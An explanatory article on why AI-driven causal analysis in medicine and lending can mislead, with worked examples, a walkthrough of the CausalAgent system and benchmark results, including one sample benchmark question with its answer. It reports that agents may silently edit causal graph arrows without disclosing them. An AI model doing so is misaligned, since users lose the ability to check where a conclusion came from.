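# Safety and Reliability of AI Systems That Support Causal Decisions in Healthcare and Finance

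## How an automated tool arrives at a causal claim

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen to an outcome if someone changed something. A causal claim is a statement about such an effect. "This drug prevents deaths" is a causal claim, whereas "patients on this drug die less often" only describes records. A doctor who prescribes the drug to prevent deaths is relying on a causal claim that could be wrong, as is a lender who assumes that a higher credit limit won't push a borrower into default.

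A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, and the outcome under the other choice stays unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Estimating a causal effect therefore requires assumptions about how the data came about. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), by Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, explains that the data cannot confirm those assumptions. For most of the field's history, specialists worked through them by hand. Software now does a growing share of this work, and some recent systems use a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots, to carry out the whole analysis, from an uploaded table to a written conclusion.

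### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A hospital model can predict very well which patients will die and still be useless for judging whether an intervention, such as a drug, would save them. Anything that tends to accompany death improves the prediction, whether or not it contributes to the death. For example, a visit from the chaplain is probably a decent predictor of death, but cancelling the visit would not save the patient.

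The same problem arises in credit. *The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency* (Huang, Leung and colleagues, 2020) studies shoppers who borrow from the online platform they buy from. The lender's algorithm sets each customer's credit limit. Customers with higher incomes usually get higher limits and also tend to be lower credit risks, so in the records high limits tend to go with few late payments. A model trained on such records might forecast late payment accurately, but a manager who read it causally could conclude that raising everyone's limit would reduce defaults. The manager needs to know how the same borrower would have paid with a different limit, and an accurate forecast doesn't provide that.

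### A drug that looks harmful

An invented example shows how large the error can get. A hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases. A drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% among severe cases and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. Doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients, treating 400 severe cases and 100 mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
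|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

In the bottom row, 25% of treated patients died, against 16% of untreated patients, so that row alone makes the drug appear to increase deaths. Severity produces this reversal because it led doctors to prescribe the drug and also made death more likely. This makes severity a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

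The repair is to ask what would have happened to all 1,000 patients under each policy. If everyone had taken the drug, 30% of the 500 severe patients and 5% of the 500 mild ones would have died, which makes 175 deaths, or 17.5%. If no one had, the figure would have been 250 deaths, or 25%. The difference is the *average treatment effect*, the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one:

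0.5 × (30% − 40%) + 0.5 × (5% − 10%) = −7.5 percentage points.

That line involves two separate tasks. *Identification* means showing that the available data can yield the effect at all, under stated assumptions. Here, the assumption is that among patients of equal severity, the doctors' choice of treatment was unrelated to how a patient would have fared anyway. *Estimation* then means computing the effect and its uncertainty. The 5% for treated mild patients is imprecise because it rests on only five deaths. Data on more patients would make it more precise but would not help with identification. If the doctors also considered frailty and nobody recorded it, 7.5 points is the wrong answer at any sample size.

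A worse problem is that the same table could have come from a different process. Suppose doctors assigned the drug by coin toss, nurses recorded severity a week later, and the drug itself made many patients severe. Severity would then be a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment acts on the outcome. The crude comparison would be correct, and the drug would raise deaths by 9 points. The table fits both accounts, but they imply opposite prescriptions. To choose between them, someone has to know when the nurses recorded severity.

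Analysts write such knowledge down as a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The arrow between severity and treatment points to treatment in the first story and to severity in the second. A graph also helps analysts spot a *collider*, a common effect of two variables. If either a severe infection or heart disease can get someone admitted to hospital, then admission is a collider, and an analyst who looks only at inpatients will find a link between the two conditions that doesn't exist outside the hospital. Adjusting for a variable can therefore remove an error or create one, depending on where the arrows point.

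A clinician who reads "reduces mortality by 7.5 points" on a screen doesn't see how the tool arrived at that figure. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking, or to miss a problem because the software failed to flag it. The risk is higher with causal output than with most other output, because the part that needs checking usually isn't on the screen.

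### Four kinds of tool

It helps to sort the software by who or what supplies the causal assumptions.

A risk score predicts an outcome and makes no causal claim, but people act on the score as if it showed what their action would do. Credit scores have a further problem, because lenders see repayment only for loans they made. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) allowed for confounders missing from the data, and the resulting risk score differed substantively from a benchmark score that predicts default among funded applications only.

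An analyst using a treatment-effect estimator specifies the causal question by naming the treatment, the outcome and the confounders, and the software estimates the effect. The method of Huang and colleagues fits two models. One predicts late payment from the credit line and the borrower's features. The other gives the probability that the lender would offer such a borrower that line. For a given line, the software averages the first model's predictions for all borrowers as if each had that line. It then corrects the average using the borrowers who actually had it. For each of them, it divides the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes by the probability from the second model, so borrowers with an unusual line for their profile count for more.

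To measure how much the correction helped, Huang and colleagues needed a known true effect, so they combined real customer records with artificially generated outcomes. In one such setting, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) missed the true effect by 73.5% without the correction and by 3.0% with it. For a simple neural network, the errors were 3.2% and 2.0%. The error from ignoring confounding therefore depended heavily on the model, and a lender with only real data could not measure it, because the true effect would be unknown. The method also assumes that the confounders are among the recorded features.

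Even when the confounders are available, an estimator will produce results for values that the data barely cover. *Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning* (2025) estimates that raising a consumer's credit limit from 0 to 20,000 increases spending by about 139% at the 90th percentile, but by only 32% at the 10th. The average limit in the data is 8,042 with a standard deviation of 3,184, so 20,000 is almost four standard deviations above the mean. Few customers can have had a limit that high, so the upper end of the estimate depends heavily on the model.

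A causal discovery algorithm infers the causal graph from data, a job that the estimator leaves to the analyst. The best-known example, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link when the two variables are statistically independent, possibly after holding others fixed, and then works out what arrow directions it can. In the simplest case, given by Cinelli and colleagues, X and Y are unrelated but each is related to Z. If no other variables are involved, and if causal links always show up as statistical association, the only graph that fits is one in which X and Y both cause Z. Usually several graphs fit equally well, and the algorithm can then determine which variables are linked but not which way the arrow points.

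The fourth kind is the causal analysis agent, an LLM with access to tools, which chooses a method, runs the code and writes up the conclusion. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes Causal-Copilot, which automates both discovery and effect estimation and is meant to make them usable by non-specialists. In medicine, *MRAgent* scans the literature for pairs of exposures and diseases, then tests them by Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited genetic variants as if they were randomly assigned. In an example from the documentation of *causal_agent*, the user provides only a data file, a one-line description of it and the question "What is the effect of education on income?", and the tool returns an effect estimate. The user lists no confounders and draws no graph. Those decisions still have to be made, and in an agent the language model often makes them.

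### CausalAgent, from upload to report

*CausalAgent* (Zhu, Chen and Cai, February 2026) describes one of these systems in enough detail to show where its assumptions enter. The system, also called CausalAgent, is unrelated to the similarly named package above. It divides the work among three components, for data processing, structure learning and reporting, all built on the language model GLM-4.6. The paper is a short demonstration with one worked case and no accuracy score.

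The user uploads a file called sachs.csv and asks for a causal analysis. The file holds measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, from a 2005 study by Karen Sachs and colleagues that has become a standard test for discovery algorithms. The user doesn't name a treatment or an outcome, or say where the rows came from. The first unstated assumption is therefore that every row describes the same system under the same conditions, which can easily be false for these data. Ramsey and Andrews (2018), in *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model*, explain that the full set has nine files and 7,466 cells, with a different experimental intervention behind each file. When they ran their own algorithm on the pooled cells without the information about interventions, the graph had several extra arrows and a number of errors. Zhu and colleagues don't specify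 which version of the data they used.

Next, the data-processing component counts missing values, draws a correlation map and rates the file for "causal analysis friendliness". It also infers what each variable means from its name, which assumes that the names are accurate. Ramsey and Andrews mention that some names in the Sachs files differ from those in the published article. Names can also introduce causal beliefs. Bazgir, Habibdoust Lafmajani and Zhang (2025) observe in *Beyond Correlation* that LLMs are good at guessing from two variables' names which one causes the other, but struggle to tell cause from correlation in observational data.

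CausalAgent then selects an algorithm. Its library contains PC and some methods designed for hidden confounders, and in the demonstration it selects PC on the grounds that the data come from a dense biological network. In its standard form, PC assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. This is a strong assumption for 11 molecules in a living cell, and Ramsey and Andrews report that the literature often asserts at least one shared cause of two of them, Akt and Erk, outside the data. A statistician who chose PC would be expected to defend the choice, but here the system makes it, and Zhu and colleagues present it as an advantage that the user need not interpret the raw output.

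The system also checks graphs for cycles, since the standard theory requires that no chain of arrows lead back to its starting point. If it finds one, the language model proposes which arrows to change, drawing on statistical associations and "domain priors" (background knowledge about the subject). This step assumes that the process being studied has no feedback and that the model's background knowledge is right. The first assumption is doubtful in cell biology. Ramsey and Andrews found that the proteins Raf and Mek influence each other, and the literature they surveyed supports this finding.

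Using background knowledge to correct a causal graph can be reasonable, and a biologist would also overrule an algorithm that drew an absurd arrow. But afterwards nobody can tell which arrows came from the data. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists similar small changes that an agent might make without reporting them, such as dropping a variable or giving an ambiguous link a direction to make the graph easier to read. Zheng and colleagues argue that once an agent proposes or orients arrows, the graph is no longer the output of a well-specified discovery method. Their own platform, causal-learn+, builds on the same open-source library from which CausalAgent takes its PC algorithm, but it keeps the language model out of the graph computation and requires a user or domain expert to approve any constraint. They offer an argument and one case study,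 on personality questionnaires, and do not count how often agents make such edits in practice, but their narrower point that these edits obscure where the arrows came from seems clearly right.

CausalAgent's written report turns the graph into advice by naming Akt and Pka as "master regulators" and recommending them as priority targets for drug intervention studies. This is at least plausible for Pka. It is less plausible for Akt, because the accepted arrows run into it from Pka and Erk, although Ramsey and Andrews cite one model with feedback that finds an arrow from Akt to Pka. Direction matters because a molecule at the receiving end of an arrow makes a poor master regulator, and direction is also what discovery algorithms get wrong most easily on these data. The method in *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) correctly linked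 Erk with Akt and Mek with Raf, but sometimes drew arrows backwards. Even a perfect graph of this kind contains no effect sizes, so the recommendation also assumes that the effects are large enough to be worth targeting with a drug.

Finally, the user asks what would happen to Erk if someone intervened on Mek. This is a true intervention question, and answering it properly requires identification and then estimation. CausalAgent answers by combining the graph with domain priors. Mek's influence on Erk is textbook biology, which an LLM can be expected to know, but when Ramsey and Andrews ran their algorithm with the interventions included, it did not find the arrow from Mek to Erk. CausalAgent could therefore give the right answer even if its own analysis had missed the link, and the user would then trust the analysis more than they should. With a hospital's unpublished records, the LLM would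 have no textbook knowledge to make up for a missed link.

The future work that Zhu and colleagues describe includes structure learning with hidden confounders (although the library already has methods for it), quantitative effect estimation, and expert feedback for high-risk settings such as healthcare and finance. In the demonstration, the user provides a file, a one-sentence request and a follow-up question. The workflow then produces a report recommending drug targets without having a biologist approve any arrow in the causal graph.

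## Why more data and a better fit do not make a causal claim right

More records or a better-fitting model will not correct a wrong assumption about how the data arose. A hospital or bank that doubts a causal claim will often ask for one or the other, which is sensible when the goal is a forecast. The temptation to rely on large datasets is growing. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* describes a push to replace randomized trials with analyses of such datasets, which already inform medical guidelines.

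### Bias that stays when the sample grows

The drug calculation in the previous section, which weighted the death rates of severe and mild cases by their share of all patients, is an instance of the *back-door adjustment formula*:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

Here do(X = x) means that someone sets the treatment X to x, rather than observing that it is x. Z stands for the variables that the analyst adjusts for. The formula gives the right answer if Z contains nothing that X affects and blocks every path between X and the outcome Y that starts with an arrow into X. Both conditions are about the causal graph, so an analyst can't check them by looking at the columns of a data file.

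Suppose Z leaves something out. In the simplest linear case the truth is

Y = τX + γU + ε,

where τ is the effect of interest, ε is noise and U is a confounder that nobody recorded. An analyst who regresses Y on X alone will get, on average, τ + γδ, where δ is the slope from regressing U on X. The extra term γδ is the *omitted-variable bias*. It multiplies the confounder's influence on the outcome by its association with the treatment, and the sample size doesn't appear in it.

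A larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not remove the bias. *Some statistical memes which sound correct but aren't quite* describes the answer from a bigger but biased database as "more precise but no less wrong". Suppose the drug has no effect, the bias is 0.1, and both the treatment and the leftover noise have variance 1. With 100 patients, a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30, which includes zero. With 10,000 patients it runs from 0.08 to 0.12, and with a million from 0.098 to 0.102. The small study would be inconclusive, while the larger ones would report a definite effect that doesn't exist.

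Flexible machine learning has the same problem. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the bias from a hidden confounder that also covers machine-learned models. The bias is a product of several factors, and only one can be estimated from the data. That factor is the spread of the outcome that the recorded variables leave unexplained, divided by the unexplained spread of the treatment. A better model of the outcome shrinks it, so fit has some value. But recorded variables that better predict the *treatment* make it larger, and a hidden confounder that explains a given share of the remaining variation can then cause more bias. The other factors describe how much of the remaining variation the confounder explains and how closely its influences on treatment and outcome are correlated, which can't be estimated from any dataset that lacks the confounder.

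### A better fit with the wrong sign

The obvious lesson would be to adjust for everything available. A three-variable example shows why this can backfire. Let X be the dose of a drug, Y a score for side effects, and C a score for follow-up care. Follow-up increases with the dose, because doctors watch high doses more closely, and it also increases with side effects:

Y = 0.5X + u
C = X + Y + e

X, u and e are independent and have variance 1. Each extra unit of the drug therefore adds 0.5 to the side effects.

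Regressing Y on X gives the correct slope of 0.5. The dose contributes 0.25 to Y's total variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so R-squared (the share of variance that the regression explains) is 0.2. An analyst might well want to raise it.

Now add C. Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = 1.5X + u + e, so anyone who knows the dose and the follow-up score can work out u + e. Since u and e vary equally, the best guess for u is half of that sum, 0.5(C − 1.5X). The best prediction of Y is then

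0.5X + 0.5(C − 1.5X) = −0.25X + 0.5C.

The unexplained variance falls from 1 to 0.5, so R-squared triples to 1 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.6. The drug now appears to *reduce* side effects.

This happens because C, the amount of follow-up, is a collider, meaning that a higher dose and worse side effects both increase it. Among patients with the same amount of follow-up, those on a high dose therefore tend to have milder side effects. Testing the model on new patients wouldn't expose the error, since C helps to predict their side effects too and R-squared would stay near 0.6. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) distinguishes prediction, where a model may include a collider to gain accuracy, from effect estimation, where an analyst should normally leave it out. Software that selects variables by predictive accuracy would keep C.

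The same sign change occurs with other numbers. A worked example in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) turns a true effect of 0.20 into an estimate of −0.19. It also seems to happen in published research. Several epidemiological studies found that heavier smoking was associated with a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and *Regression and Causality* (2020) attributes this to adjusting for a collider.

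The common rule of adjusting only for variables that precede the treatment would exclude C, but it isn't safe in general. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) examines whether adjusting for a particular variable helps in each of 17 small graphs. In one graph, the variable precedes the treatment, but adjusting for it creates bias because it is a common effect of two hidden causes, one of which also affects the treatment and the other the outcome. Adjusting for a variable that follows the treatment does no harm in some of the other graphs. The paper concludes that "structural knowledge is indispensable", meaning that someone has to know which variables affect which.

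### Graphs that no amount of data can tell apart

An algorithm can't always work out the arrows either. Suppose we have only X and Y from the example above, and both are normally distributed. The data came from X → Y, with Y = 0.5X + u. Now suppose the arrow is reversed, so that Y has variance 1.25 and X = 0.4Y + v, where v is independent noise with variance 0.8. X again has variance 1, and its covariance with Y is again 0.5. The two models produce exactly the same distribution, so they fit equally well with a hundred records or a billion. But raising X by one unit increases Y by 0.5 under the first model and has no effect on Y under the second.

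Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* when they imply the same independences among the variables. With three variables, the graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are unrelated once Z is held fixed. But Z is a mediator in the first and a confounder in the last, so estimating the total effect of X on Y requires adjusting for Z in the last but not in the first. The earlier drug table is harder because treatment, severity and death are all associated with one another. With no independence to rule any out, all six causal orderings fit the data. Knowing that death comes last leaves two orderings, the same two that led to opposite prescriptions earlier.

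This is why discovery algorithms usually leave several possible graphs. Some methods select a single graph by assuming, for instance, that the noise has a particular distribution. But Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* that such assumptions are untestable too. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without cycles.) With real data, the output of the standard PC algorithm can even depend on the order of the columns in the file.

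An experiment would settle the X and Y case quickly, since someone could change X and see whether Y moves. Records alone can't.

### Patients whom nobody treated

Even with the right graph and every confounder recorded, some effects remain out of reach. *Positivity* is the requirement that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment:

0 < P(X = 1 | Z = z) < 1 for every z.

The adjustment formula requires the death rate among frail patients who took the drug, but if doctors never gave it to frail patients, that rate can't be calculated from the data. A regression will still produce a number by extrapolating from less frail patients. More records from the same hospital don't help, because they add more untreated frail patients and still no treated ones. Estimates can also be unreliable when treatment is rare. If one frail patient in a hundred got the drug, a method that weights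 patients by the inverse of that probability counts this one person a hundred times, and the estimate for the whole group depends on how that person happened to fare. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject, because they don't observe whether those applicants would have repaid.

A predictive model can create such a gap. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and carries serious risks, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 such patients go without ECMO, and more of them die. When the developers retrain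 the model on the newer records, its prediction for these patients drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the new records can't show this because none of these patients received it.

### A model that does harm and still looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that routine monitoring with the usual accuracy measures can fail to catch a model like this. In its example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

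As an invented example, suppose radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours but raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Patients | Survivors when everyone got radiotherapy | Survivors under the model's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 500 | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |

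The new policy causes 100 more deaths. The centre judges the model by its AUC, the most popular measure of how well a model separates patients who survive from patients who don't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With only two groups of patients, those with slow tumours and those with fast ones, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of patients who died who had fast tumours. Before the change it was (300/500 + 300/500)/2 = 0.60. Afterwards it is (300/400 + 400/600)/2 = 0.71. The AUC rose because withholding treatment from patients with fast tumours widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

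The theorem applies when a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment never hurts. The AUC will then stay the same or rise, and any group that loses a treatment that worked is worse off. Both results hold however accurate the model was on the historical data.

The reverse also happens. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 500 high-risk patients each have a 40% chance of a heart attack and 500 low-risk patients each have a 20% chance. A model identifies the high-risk group, and the drug lowers their risk to 20%. This prevents 100 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50 because both groups now have the same risk. A manager who watched only the AUC would probably switch the model off.

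The other standard check is calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual survival, such as whether about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance survive. This check does detect a change in the radiotherapy case, because the model still predicts 40% for fast tumours and only 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if each group either kept its old treatment or got a new one with the same result. A helpful model must therefore lose calibration too, so staff can't tell from the loss alone whether to worry. If they update the model to predict 20%, they make the exclusion permanent, as in the ECMO case.

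The proofs cover only a single yes-or-no feature and a past policy that treated everyone or no one, and most hospitals are more complicated. In the supporting simulations, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and their AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. How often this happens in real hospitals is an open question. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get the model and comparing their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this is the gold standard but note that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Developers can instead build models that predict the outcome under each treatment option. Without trial data, however, those models still have to assume that no confounder was left out.

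### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Nobody can measure an unrecorded confounder, but an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. This is *sensitivity analysis*. A popular version is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A confounder could explain away the whole association if it were linked to both the treatment and the outcome by risk ratios of this size, but not if both links were weaker.

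The drug table is a useful test of the E-value because its confounder, severity, is known. In the full table, severe cases are four times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and severity multiplies the risk of death by at least four. Suppose an analyst has only the bottom row, where 25% of treated patients and 16% of untreated patients died. The risk ratio is 25/16 = 1.5625, and the E-value is 1.5625 + √(1.5625 × 0.5625) = 2.5. Severity is easily strong enough to exceed that threshold, but the analyst might think such a strong confounder is unlikely, because the E-value doesn't show whether one exists. A doctor would immediately ask how sick the treated patients were.

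After adjustment for severity, the risk of death is 17.5% with the drug and 25% without it, a risk ratio of 0.7. Because the ratio is below 1, the E-value is calculated from its inverse and is about 2.2. Frailty could therefore cancel the drug's benefit if it were 2.2 times as common among untreated patients and multiplied the risk of death by the same amount. This is a serious concern if doctors tend to avoid giving the drug to frail patients, but if they prescribe it more often to those patients, correcting for frailty would make the drug look better.

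Sometimes the E-value is large enough to be meaningful evidence for a causal claim. Early studies of smoking and lung cancer found a risk ratio of around 9, which gives an E-value above 17, and it's hard to think of a hidden trait linked that strongly to both. Even in this case, Cinelli and colleagues recall, consensus came from many studies with different kinds of evidence, over the objections of Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics.

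Regression has its own version. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that if hidden confounders explain at most a share A of the remaining variation in the treatment and a share B of the remaining variation in the outcome, the bias can't exceed

√(B × A/(1 − A)) × S,

where S is the scale factor described earlier. Take an estimate of 0.2 with S = 1. If an expert is confident that both shares are at most 10%, the bias is at most 0.105, so the effect is positive. If the shares could be 20%, the bias could reach 0.224 and the sign is in doubt. The break-even point is about 18%. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call this the robustness value, and *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes it as a recommended part of routine reporting.

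Software can compute all of these numbers, and an agent could easily add them to a report, but it is harder to decide whether 18% is a lot. It helps to compare the hidden confounder with a recorded one, for example by asking whether anything missing from a loan file could matter as much as income. The person answering needs to know what the file leaves out. There is also no agreed threshold for calling a result robust. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) states that for one set of its own results the verdict depends on a "subjective judgment about the cutoff". The methods also measure a confounder's strength in different ways, and the data can't show which way is right.

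### Ranges instead of a single number

A more cautious approach is to report every effect that is compatible with the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this idea in 1990. In the drug data, 125 of the 500 treated patients died, and nobody knows how the 500 untreated patients would have fared on the drug. If everyone had been treated, the death rate would have been between 12.5% (if all of the untreated patients would have survived on the drug) and 62.5% (if all of them would have died). By the same reasoning, the death rate without the drug would have been between 8% and 58%. The average treatment effect therefore lies between −45.5 and +54.5 percentage points.

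That range needs no assumption about confounders, but for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome it is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so this method alone can never determine whether a drug helps or harms. Narrowing the range requires an assumption. For example, if a pharmacologist is willing to assume that the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the upper end drops to zero. Readers should be told that the direction of the effect then comes from this assumption.

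Padh and colleagues apply a similar idea to the graph itself. The user marks each possible arrow as certain, ruled out or unknown. The method searches the graphs that fit those marks and reports the smallest and largest effects it finds. For the drug table with the severity arrow left unknown, the range would be −7.5 to +9 points, and a nurse who remembers when severity was recorded could narrow it to one number. Larger problems need an efficient search because the number of possible graphs grows very quickly as variables are added. On simulated data with randomly chosen unknown arrows, the reported range contained the true effect in at least 97% of runs, but it was on average more than twice as wide as necessary.

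Padh and colleagues also tested the method on data for 747 children from a trial of home visits for low-birth-weight children. The data had artificially introduced selection bias and simulated outcomes, so the true effect was known to be 4.7. Instead of having an expert mark the arrows, they ran the PC algorithm on ten different orderings of the variables, treated arrows that always appeared as certain, and ruled out those that never did. The resulting range, 2.4 to 7.2, contains the true effect. But when they resampled the data, each end of the range had a standard deviation of about 2, so the lower end is only about one standard deviation above zero. And if PC makes the same mistake in every ordering, the method will treat that mistake as certain, though a domain expert could catch it by reviewing the arrows.

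The method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders, although Padh and colleagues acknowledge that in practice there is "virtually always confounding". Sensitivity analysis, by contrast, allows for a hidden confounder but assumes that the recorded variables belong in the adjustment, so an E-value for the collider example would measure the robustness of an estimate with the wrong sign. An analyst who is unsure about both hidden confounders and which variables to adjust for would need to combine the two approaches, and would still have to decide which arrows to leave open and how strong a hidden confounder could be.

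## Benchmark tests of AI systems as causal analysts

A test of an AI system as a causal analyst needs a correct answer from outside the data, because accurate predictions for new patients or borrowers don't show whether a causal claim is right. Some benchmark designers take this answer from analyses that experts have published. Others simulate data with an effect they have chosen, so they know its true size. Published answers can be wrong, or a model may have memorised them, and simulated data can be tidier than real hospital or bank data.

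### Naming a research design and filling it in

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests systems against published answers to 174 causal questions on 139 real datasets, taken from 73 research papers and three textbooks. For each question, the system gets the data file, a description of the columns and some background on the study. It must return a full research design and an effect estimate with its standard error. The benchmark scores the design and the estimate separately, to distinguish a system that chose the right design but made a coding error from one that misunderstood the problem.

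The most common design in the set is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Naming the design is easier than giving the rest of a complete answer, which includes the columns for time, group, treatment and outcome, the effect being estimated, and the variables to adjust for. The list of adjustment variables must contain every variable the design needs and none that would create bias, such as a mediator or a collider.

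In February 2026, a leading language model named the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got the whole specification right for only 38%. Newer models would probably do better, so these scores are out of date. The gap is still a useful warning that naming the right strategy, such as difference-in-differences, is little evidence that the details are right. However, the 38% reflects strict scoring, because an answer fails for mislabeling the type of effect just as it does for including a collider among the controls. The other 62% of answers were therefore not necessarily misleading.

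The bigger problem is that the answer key follows the original researchers' choices, so a system loses marks for a valid design they didn't use and gains them for repeating a mistake they made. Sawarni and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only papers with a clear and defensible strategy. That selection also means that nearly every question can be answered from the data, at least in the view of the researchers who published the study. All 120 questions from research papers come from political science, and the other 54 come from popular textbooks that may well be in a model's training data.

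### An exam with a hidden causal model

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates all its test problems to avoid both memorised answers and doubtful answer keys. A program first generates a causal graph. A language model then names the variables after things in a real domain and writes a short story about how they affect one another, and an automated audit checks the story against the graph. Finally, the program simulates a data file. In many files, it replaces important variables with several noisy measurements and gives the true values for only a small share of the rows. The agent being tested receives the story and the file and can run code, but has no internet access. For some questions, the graph doesn't identify the effect, and the correct response is *abstention*, which means declining to estimate it.

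Leban and colleagues ran twelve agents three times on each of two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published studies. The hard exam has 200, most with much noisier measurements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rates on tasks graded right or wrong, with 96.1% on the realistic exam and 90.4% on the hard one. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 81.0% and 69.0%, which shows how quickly such scores go out of date.

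Astra gave 32 wrong answers on these tasks across all runs, and 26 of them had the wrong sign for an effect. In medicine, that kind of error can mean recommending a treatment that harms patients.

Nearly every agent could work out the graph from the story, because the story states which variable affects which. In the realistic exam, 606 of 612 attempts were perfect, and three of the six failures were safety refusals by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the earlier drug example, the answer depended on whether nurses recorded severity before or after treatment. A *CausalDS* story would include that information, but a hospital's data file usually comes with only column names and perhaps a short description. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can read a causal account someone else has written, but they don't show whether models could produce one themselves.

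The ability to run code doesn't seem to be the main constraint either. *CausalPitfalls* (Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on known traps such as selection bias and Simpson's paradox (the kind of reversal seen in the drug table), and compares direct answers with answers reached by writing code. In *CausalDS*, where every agent could run code, only about 5% of failures came from the tools. About 43% were reasoning errors, and 52% were materially wrong numerical answers to answerable questions.

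### One question in full

The commonest reasoning error was to claim that the data identify an effect when they don't. One exam question shows how this happens.

Farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigating. A field gets irrigated only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion by disturbing the topsoil. Subsoil permeability, which nobody has measured, reduces erosion because more water soaks in.

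The agent has to say which recorded variables an analyst must *not* adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. It can list them, answer "no_backdoor" if adjustment can't identify the effect but some other method can, or answer "non_id" if no method can. The correct answer is "non_id".

Adjustment fails because permeability is a confounder and isn't in the data. But the subsidy seems to offer another way to estimate irrigation's effect on erosion. It changes who irrigates, affects erosion only through irrigation, and is unrelated to the soil. Economists call such a variable an *instrument* and use it much like a coin toss. They divide the difference in average erosion between high-subsidy and low-subsidy fields by the difference in the share of fields irrigated.

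Invented numbers can illustrate the result of this calculation. Suppose half of the fields have permeable subsoil, and erosion in tons per hectare is as follows.

| Subsoil | Without irrigation | With irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Permeable | 2 | 3 |
| Impermeable | 4 | never observed |

With a low subsidy, nobody irrigates, and average erosion is 3 tons. With a high subsidy, farmers irrigate the permeable fields, and average erosion is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 tons. Average erosion rises by 0.5 tons and the share of irrigated fields by 0.5, so the instrument gives an effect of 0.5/0.5 = 1 ton.

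An effect of 1 ton is correct for the permeable fields. The impermeable fields are never irrigated at any subsidy, so the data contain no information about how irrigation would affect them. The average effect over all fields would be 1 ton if irrigation also added 1 ton there, and 3 tons if it added 5, but the data would be identical in both cases.

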